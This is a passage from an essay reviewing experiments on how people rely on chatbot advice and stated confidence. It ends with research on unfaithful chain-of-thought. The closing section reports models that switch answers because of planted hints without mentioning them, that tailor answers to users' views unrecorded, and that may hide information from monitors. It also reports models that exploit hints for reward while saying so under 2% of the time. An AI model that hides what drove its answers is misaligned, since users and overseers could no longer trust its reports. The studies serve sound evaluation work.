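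Experiment 5 tested whether people also act differently. Its 52 participants made a choice, saw an adviser's, and could then switch. When the adviser disagreed, their odds of switching were about four times as high if the adviser was an algorithm.

Participants also judged quicker choices to be more confident, and this effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot. Response time is a sensible cue to a person's confidence, since people tend to slow down when they are unsure. It works less well for a chatbot, because a model that answers without reasoning first does about as much computation for each token whether or not it can answer correctly. A long wait may just be due to a long reply or a busy server.

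Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people thought the machine was more confident because they expected it to be more accurate. In their seventh experiment, 57 participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each choice was correct. The researchers then made both algorithms equally accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had been more accurate before (58.9 against 55.1), so beliefs about accuracy affect how confident an algorithm seems. But a 25-point difference in accuracy produced a confidence gap of less than 4 points, while the word "robot" produced a gap of 8 to 12, so expected accuracy may not explain the whole effect.

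The emotion task fits this explanation fairly well, since many people probably doubt that a machine can read faces better than they can. In this task, participants also thought that whichever they watched second, the person or the algorithm, was more confident. Some said afterwards that the other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have raised their opinion of the machine.

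These agents picked an option without giving reasons, and none of them was a chatbot. Colombatto and Fleming registered the experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, when many people had little experience of language models. The gap also shrank as participants watched more choices, though it didn't disappear.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People's assumptions about a model matter most when they would otherwise admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

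The researchers chose these questions because the model nearly always got them wrong. When asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical nature, but she drives a Toyota. The reply contained no sign of doubt, and a person who hadn't seen the film had no obvious reason to suspect it.

In one experiment, participants without access to AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those with access declined 3%. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the pooled unpaid groups, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Since the AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right, the AI's advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

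The participants were unpaid and lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. Someone who thought the AI was probably wrong could still copy its answer, much as a model can guess on a benchmark that doesn't penalise guesses. This could explain part of the fall from 44% to 3%, though it wouldn't explain why people were so confident.

Three experiments therefore also included groups who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, as in Artificial Analysis's test, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, a reminder of the rule appeared with every question. In experiment 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as AI summaries often do in search engines.

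| Experiment | Payment | Declined, alone | Declined, with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. In experiments 2 and 3, where they could choose whether to ask the AI for advice, payment made them ask less often. It also led them to decline somewhat more questions in experiments 3 and 4, but still far fewer than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this.

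In experiment 3, paid participants without the AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, which works out to an average loss of half a cent per question. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six questions. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. I don't think that follows, at least not for each participant, because nobody told them the advice was bad. Under the payment rule, answering made sense for anyone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time. The experiments show that people's expectations were far too high for these six questions, but not whether they would be too high for the questions people usually ask.

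### Following right and wrong advice

When a chatbot is sometimes right, people have a chance to tell its good advice from its bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

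In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on problems alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each problem, with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly over half of the problems. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

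Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got only 45.8% of the problems right, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake without it. Others may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. Accuracy is a better guide to the chatbot's effect. Participants got 71.0% of problems right where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, 14 points below the score of people working alone.

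In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. So people can become more selective, although the effects of the money and the feedback can't be separated in this experiment. Even these participants got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem they had to solve without it.

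### Confidence in the finished answer

People who use a model may also become more confident in their own work. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with a chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without one. Confidence didn't fall significantly among participants who happened to get more wrong advice. In the third experiment, participants reported their confidence in each answer separately, and it again didn't differ significantly between problems with right and wrong advice.

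In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Participants who knew more about AI tended to judge their own performance less accurately.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied how closely people check AI advice. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip, and offered them GPT-4 plans with an important step secretly removed. They used omissions because planning an event has no single right answer. Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time, despite an on-screen warning that it could contain mistakes. The missing step appeared in 15% of the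 plans by people who had asked for advice, compared with 30% of those by people who hadn't.

However, the plans written with advice were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. People chose whether to ask for advice, and those less confident in their own planning asked more often, so the advice may not be the only reason they missed the step. A second study, with 300 people, avoided this problem by assigning the advice at random. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

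In an experiment reported by PsyPost, participants were less confident in their decisions and switched answers more often when they believed their partner was a machine, though they performed no worse. This may be compatible with findings that machines can make people more confident. Someone who thinks a machine is more accurate has reason to doubt their own answer when the machine might contradict it, and to feel surer of an answer they took from the machine.

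### Is it unreasonable to assume that a model is right?

Models often are right, and using one can help even when people follow it too readily. About half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were wrong, yet participants with access to it still averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those without. If a is the share of problems on which the chatbot is right, and people go on using it in the same way, their accuracy is

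$$0.710\,a + 0.315\,(1-a)$$

This is above 45.8% whenever a is more than about 36%, and it would be 67% with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time. The MIT Media Lab also describes a study in which people judged whether items were real or fake, and discussing the items with a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

A person who knows nothing else about an answer can reasonably start from how often the model is right. If it is right on 90% of questions of this kind, 90% is a well-calibrated estimate for every answer. But because the estimate is the same for every answer, it can't help anyone decide which ones to check.

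It is a mistake to become more confident that an answer is right because the model expressed no doubt. To use invented figures, suppose a lawyer friend is right 80% of the time and leaves out any caveat in 80% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. Right answers are then four times as likely as wrong ones to lack a caveat, so a missing caveat raises the chance that the friend is right from 80% to 94%. Suppose a chatbot is also right 80% of the time, but leaves out the caveat in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A missing caveat then raises the chance only to 81%. A tenant who trusts the chatbot's plain "30 days" as much as the friend's will be about 13 percentage points too confident.

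The kind of question matters as well. The film questions concerned details that few people have written about, and participants could perhaps have guessed that a language model was unlikely to know a cartoon turtle's colour. However, when Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, though all three failed the one about Monica's car. Relying on one of those models would have been much more reasonable.

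Unlike participants in these experiments, people using a chatbot in ordinary life usually choose what to ask, can look elsewhere and may know from experience where it tends to fail. Participants may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't give them a tool that was nearly always wrong. On the other hand, most people never get the immediate feedback that made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective, and they often ask a chatbot because they can't judge the answer themselves.

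The stakes were also tiny. Losing 10 cents made people somewhat more careful, but nobody in these experiments stood to lose a 500-dollar deposit. The experiments on wrong advice also didn't use a chatbot that made only occasional mistakes. People might check such a chatbot less, because they would rarely find a mistake. A tenant who has had twenty good answers about recipes and train times may see little reason to spend 15 minutes checking a legal answer on the court's website, even though none of the earlier answers were about the law.

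## Does stated confidence lead people to rely on the right answers?

Even when a model's internal confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, readers see only the text. To measure how much of that information the text conveys, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 122 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's usual explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the participants' judgments each separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

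| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and a reader who expected an ordinary mix would have guessed too high. But this doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

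In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models' replies expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and varied in length. Readers were more confident in an answer when the reply expressed more confidence, and also when it was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than when the reply gave only the answer and a statement of confidence (0.57). Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording without regard to the models' internal confidence, so "I am sure" could accompany an answer in which the model had little confidence.

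To estimate the effect of wording that matches a model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for all three models. This was a simulation, however, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

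Honest wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Participants who saw exam questions also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants could use the wording to judge which answers to doubt, but they had no better answers to replace them with.

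### Scores that match the answers and scores that don't

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study got about 26% right without help.

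On eight puzzles the AI's confidence suited its answer, which means that it was high for right advice and low for wrong advice. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven other puzzles the AI was confident when wrong or hesitant when right, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. (It expressed medium confidence on the remaining five.)

Participants who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice if the AI was confident. Those who started with a wrong answer usually accepted right advice when the AI was confident but rejected it when the AI was hesitant. Participants also rated advice as more useful when the AI was confident (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 when it was hesitant). Whether its confidence matched the correctness of the advice made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

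Fregosi and colleagues call the suitable scores "calibrated", but their experiment comes closer to testing discrimination. On the eight puzzles with suitable scores, confidence was always high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On the seven with unsuitable scores, this was reversed. No real model separates right from wrong advice perfectly, and few have confidence scores as misleading as the reversed ones. Each participant also saw both kinds of score from the same AI, on different puzzles. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't measure the benefit of switching to a better calibrated system, and differences between the puzzles may account for some of it.

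Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration in the usual sense. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. An AI that was right 70% of the time then gave its own answer with a confidence percentage, and participants could change their answer. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, and each photo's percentage was within 15 points of the group's average.

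The researchers gave the 126 participants ten practice photos without feedback, then asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants which kind of AI they had and explained what that meant. These participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI could then identify the problem. In the table, the figure before each slash is for people who weren't told, and the figure after it is for people who were. All figures come from 30 further photos without feedback.

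| AI's average confidence | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% / 32% | 83% / 80% | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% / 29% | 73% / 73% | 11.9 / 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% / 32% | 73% / 80% | 7.2 / 8.0 |

With the calibrated AI, an average participant's accuracy would have risen from about 65% to 77%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. Miscalibration removed about 40% of that gain, and telling people about it didn't significantly reduce the loss. People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice.

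Participants lost trust in the overconfident AI's predictions, though these were as accurate as ever. The sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from its stated confidence and otherwise use it as before. The warning may have contributed to the loss of trust, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. But trust also fell among people with the underconfident AI, who had just read that such an AI is right more often than it claims. People seem to have taken either kind of miscalibration as a sign that the AI was unreliable in general.

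### What "I'm not sure, but" does

Most chatbots express doubt in words rather than percentages. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two of these groups, half the replies began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

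| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

People who saw first-person hedges in the AI's replies were significantly more accurate than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI did about as well as the best group that had it. They used an internet search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's replies without hedges. People in the first-person group searched for 34% of the questions that got a hedged reply and 23% of the others.

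Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants couldn't have known this, and 102 of the 186 who saw hedges thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. The hedges still helped, because the AI was wrong half the time and an internet search was a better source.

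A more accurate AI would reverse this result. In the first-person group, people got 43.6% of questions right when the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, and 52.0% when it was wrong and did. When the AI was right, a hedge reduced their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If a is the share of questions the AI gets right, a random hedge changes a person's accuracy by

$$8.4\,(1-a) - 3.0\,a$$

percentage points. This is positive only when a is below about 74%. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that if a chatbot is right 90% of the time, hedging at random would make its users slightly less accurate. It might also drive them away. People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), which gives developers a commercial reason to leave them out.

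### The same words from another system or in another language

The effect of a phrase also depends on what else the system says. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 50 people each, that used a trivia game. Players see a question and only the start of the AI's answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They can rely on the hidden answer, which gains points if right and loses points if wrong, or say they will look it up, which scores nothing.

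In one experiment, people played with two AIs that shared a set of moderately confident phrases. Apart from those phrases, one AI sounded certain and the other sounded doubtful. Players relied on the shared phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful AI. "I'm pretty sure" sounds more confident from an adviser who usually hedges than from one who is usually certain. Testing each phrase alone could therefore mislead a developer about what it conveys.

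Players relied on moderately confident answers more often for mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%), perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation.

Friendly greetings affected reliance less than the paper's summary might suggest. On average, opening with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the AI's warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues also report a 30% difference in reliance between people who came to see the AI as more competent and people who didn't. That difference is a correlation between perceived competence and reliance, not the effect of a greeting.

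People also interpret hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and to include an expression of confidence. GPT-4o followed each language's habits, using weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones, and strong expressions in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. When it used a strong expression, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

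When bilingual people played a similar trivia game in both languages, they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. This makes sense if Japanese speakers often hedge things they are fairly sure of. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this greater reliance offsets the extra hedging in Japanese, so the extra hedging doesn't lower the risk of overreliance.

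### Learning what the numbers mean

If a system is consistently overconfident, its users could in principle learn to correct for that. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of learning with 200 people over 50 trials each. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour was most common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, were told immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned a one-cent bonus if it was. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

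The AI was right half the time for every participant, but it used the confidence scale differently in each of four groups. The table shows its typical confidence and participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

| Group | AI's confidence when right | AI's confidence when wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
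| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard scale. The reversed scale, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

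Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a participant turns the AI's stated confidence c into a belief v, the probability that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the participant's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence as the probability that it is right. After each trial, the participant compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), then shifts b by a fraction of the error and w by a fraction of the error times the log odds of c. A surprising outcome therefore changes w a lot when the AI's confidence was 95%, but not at all when it was 50%, because the log odds are then zero. The fractions, called learning rates, vary between people and can depend on whether the AI was right.

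At the start, a typical participant in the overconfident group had a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.55, so they took a stated 80% to mean 80% but a stated 50% to mean 65%. If the AI then stated 80% and was wrong, the group's average learning rates imply that they would take the next stated 80% to mean about 72%. By the last trial, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so they took 80% to mean 88% and 50% to mean only 13%. They had learned that a stated 50% from this AI was a sign of a wrong answer, whereas people in the city-photo experiment marked down every confidence level after the warning.

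On the reversed scale, w has to become negative. Participants tended to start with a positive w, expecting more confidence to mean more accuracy. Those who learned the scale reached an average of −2.15. The others ended at about zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to reverse it.

The experiment offered unusually good conditions for learning when to rely on the AI. Someone who used its stated confidence perfectly would have correctly judged 97% of its answers as right or wrong, because its confidence when right hardly overlapped with its confidence when wrong. That separation corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Participants also got feedback on every trial within moments, without having to look anything up.

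A chatbot user seldom has either advantage. Suppose a chatbot's "90%" answers are right 80% of the time. A user would have to check about 64 of them before the ten-point gap was twice its standard error. At 15 minutes each, that would take 16 hours. Even then, the next version's "90%" answers might be right at a different rate. In the city-photo experiment, ten practice photos were also too few for anyone to learn that the AI was overconfident. It got seven right with an average stated confidence of 80%, but an AI that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets.

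### Relying less without relying better

Some designs try to make people more careful without teaching them what a system's confidence means. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three of these designs with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. For the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

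One group saw the advice unaltered, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with words the model had given a low probability shown in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
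|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words in colour | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three designs reduced overreliance on these questions. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by the ratio in the last column, and only the reminder raised it significantly. No design did so on the jars. Some designs also made people wary of good advice. For example, when people had to calculate the AI's estimate of the beans themselves, they often ignored it even when it would have improved their own. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

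Only the colours showed the model's confidence, and they were hard to use. A low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, so red words aren't necessarily wrong, and participants didn't know that the colours came from token probabilities. The reminder was identical on right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show which advice was wrong. It may have helped by prompting people to reread the question, since an LSAT problem contains everything needed to find a flaw in an argument, while a photo of a jar with 856 jellybeans gives people much less to check.

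The participants' own confidence wasn't a good guide either, since on the logic questions it rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty to them changed neither their confidence nor how much they thought they relied on the AI.

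### When doubt leads to a better answer

Many of these results are compatible, because a sign of doubt can improve someone's beliefs about an answer without improving what they do next. The effect on what they do depends on whether the doubtful answers are actually worse and what the person can use instead.

Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and sounds confident in half its answers. Its user accepts those and replaces the rest with answers from elsewhere. If the chatbot's wording reflects how likely it is to be right, the confident answers might be right 90% of the time and the hedged ones 50%. If it hedges at random, both kinds are right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the user gets a right answer, assuming the replacements are equally reliable on every question.

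| What replaces the doubtful answers | Informative wording | Random hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the user accepts every answer) | 70% | 70% |
| A guess that is right 35% of the time | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| A search that is right 75% of the time | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| A source that is right 99% of the time | 94.5% | 84.5% |

The participants who judged exam answers could replace the model's answer only with guesses like those in the second row, so they were better off keeping it even when they had good reason to doubt it. Honest wording therefore improved their beliefs but not their accuracy. People with medical questions could search the internet, so even random hedges helped them. In the city-photo experiment, people were nearly as accurate as the AI, so knowing which of its answers were weak helped them, and misleading scores hurt them.

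In the dots experiment, people only had to say whether the AI was right, not find another answer when it was wrong, so any improvement in their beliefs about the AI counted as an improvement in accuracy. Their success shows that people can learn to interpret a biased confidence scale, but not that they would then choose better answers, or that they could learn as much from a chatbot whose mistakes they rarely discover.

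The trial with logic questions and jars fits this account less well, because people who became more careful could rely only on their own reasoning. They had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their first attempt. When they rejected wrong advice, they usually still gave a wrong answer, so a design could reduce overreliance considerably without making people noticeably more accurate.

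The sources people use instead of a chatbot are usually less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones, and a chatbot is likely to hedge on the hard ones. The gains from informative wording may therefore be smaller than in the table. The tenant is an exception, because the court's website is about as reliable for an obscure deadline as for a common one. A hedge that sent the tenant there would help even if the chatbot hedged at random. A confident answer is the greater danger, because in this example it is right only 90% of the time, well below the tenant's 99% threshold.

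## Can a model's reasons be judged as a person's are?

Suppose the tenant asks why the deadline is 30 days, and the chatbot replies that the statute gives tenants 30 days from the date they move out. The tenant can treat this reason as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the chatbot reached it. As an argument, it supports the answer if the statute does give 30 days, whoever points this out. A tenant who finds the rule in the statute doesn't need to trust the chatbot. A tenant who thinks "it got this from the statute, so it's probably right" is treating the reason as a report, which makes sense only if the chatbot did get its answer from the statute.

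Researchers call a model's report of its reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, even if that reasoning was poor. A report that gives a sound argument is still unfaithful if the model reached its answer some other way.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it does sums such as 36 + 59. The researchers found parallel paths of computation. One estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. If a sum is around 92 and ends in 5, it has to be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

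This explanation is a sound argument, because carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is a false report of how the model got the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model explains an answer through a further computation, which starts from the finished answer and may never use whatever produced it.

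Reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, since the answer can depend on them. But when Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead there. Their method for tracing the model's computation captured only part of it and took hours even for short prompts, so they could identify individual cases but not measure how common they are.

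*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test catches all of them. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would miss.

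### Planting hints

Researchers test for justifications written after the fact by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

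Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently mention the hint more often.

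| What the hint said | Switches | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

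Users often give hints like the second one without meaning to. If the tenant writes "my cousin worked in a law office and says it's 21 days, is that right?", the chatbot may agree because of the cousin but cite only the statute as its reason.

The percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 74.8% of the time in Young's version, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the scoring was probably more generous. A second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The test also counts every switch to the hinted answer, and the hint may not have caused all of them.

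Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress this information, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may simply leave out nearly everything that came before it.

Hints can also reach a model through material that a software tool returns, such as emails or browsing history. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and put signs of the user's views either in the user's message or in such material. When an answer matched those views, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded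 a decision to tailor it.

All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the signs of the user's views came from a tool, although the text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material than when a summary stated them. Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, but that can't easily explain why moving the same text made such a difference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference.

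### Is leaving something out the same as misreporting it?

Any readable account of a model's computation has to omit most of it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, therefore argue that when a chain of thought leaves out a hint, this may only show that it is incomplete. They tested mostly small models, which left out the hint at least 80% of the time. In many settings, though, more than a fifth of the chains of thought that left it out still affected the answer, because replacing the text with three dots changed the answer.

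They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89$$

and the tenant normally reads only one. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an account false. But someone who uses the account to decide whether the answer is reliable can still go badly wrong if it omits the very thing that changed the answer.

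A more favourable test is whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each one would decide when one or two details changed, first without its explanation and then with it. If the accuracy of these predictions is a without the explanation and b with it, the explanation's value is

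$$\frac{b-a}{1-a}$$

or the share of the possible improvement that it delivers. For example, a rise from 80% to 86% gives 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it was acting on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

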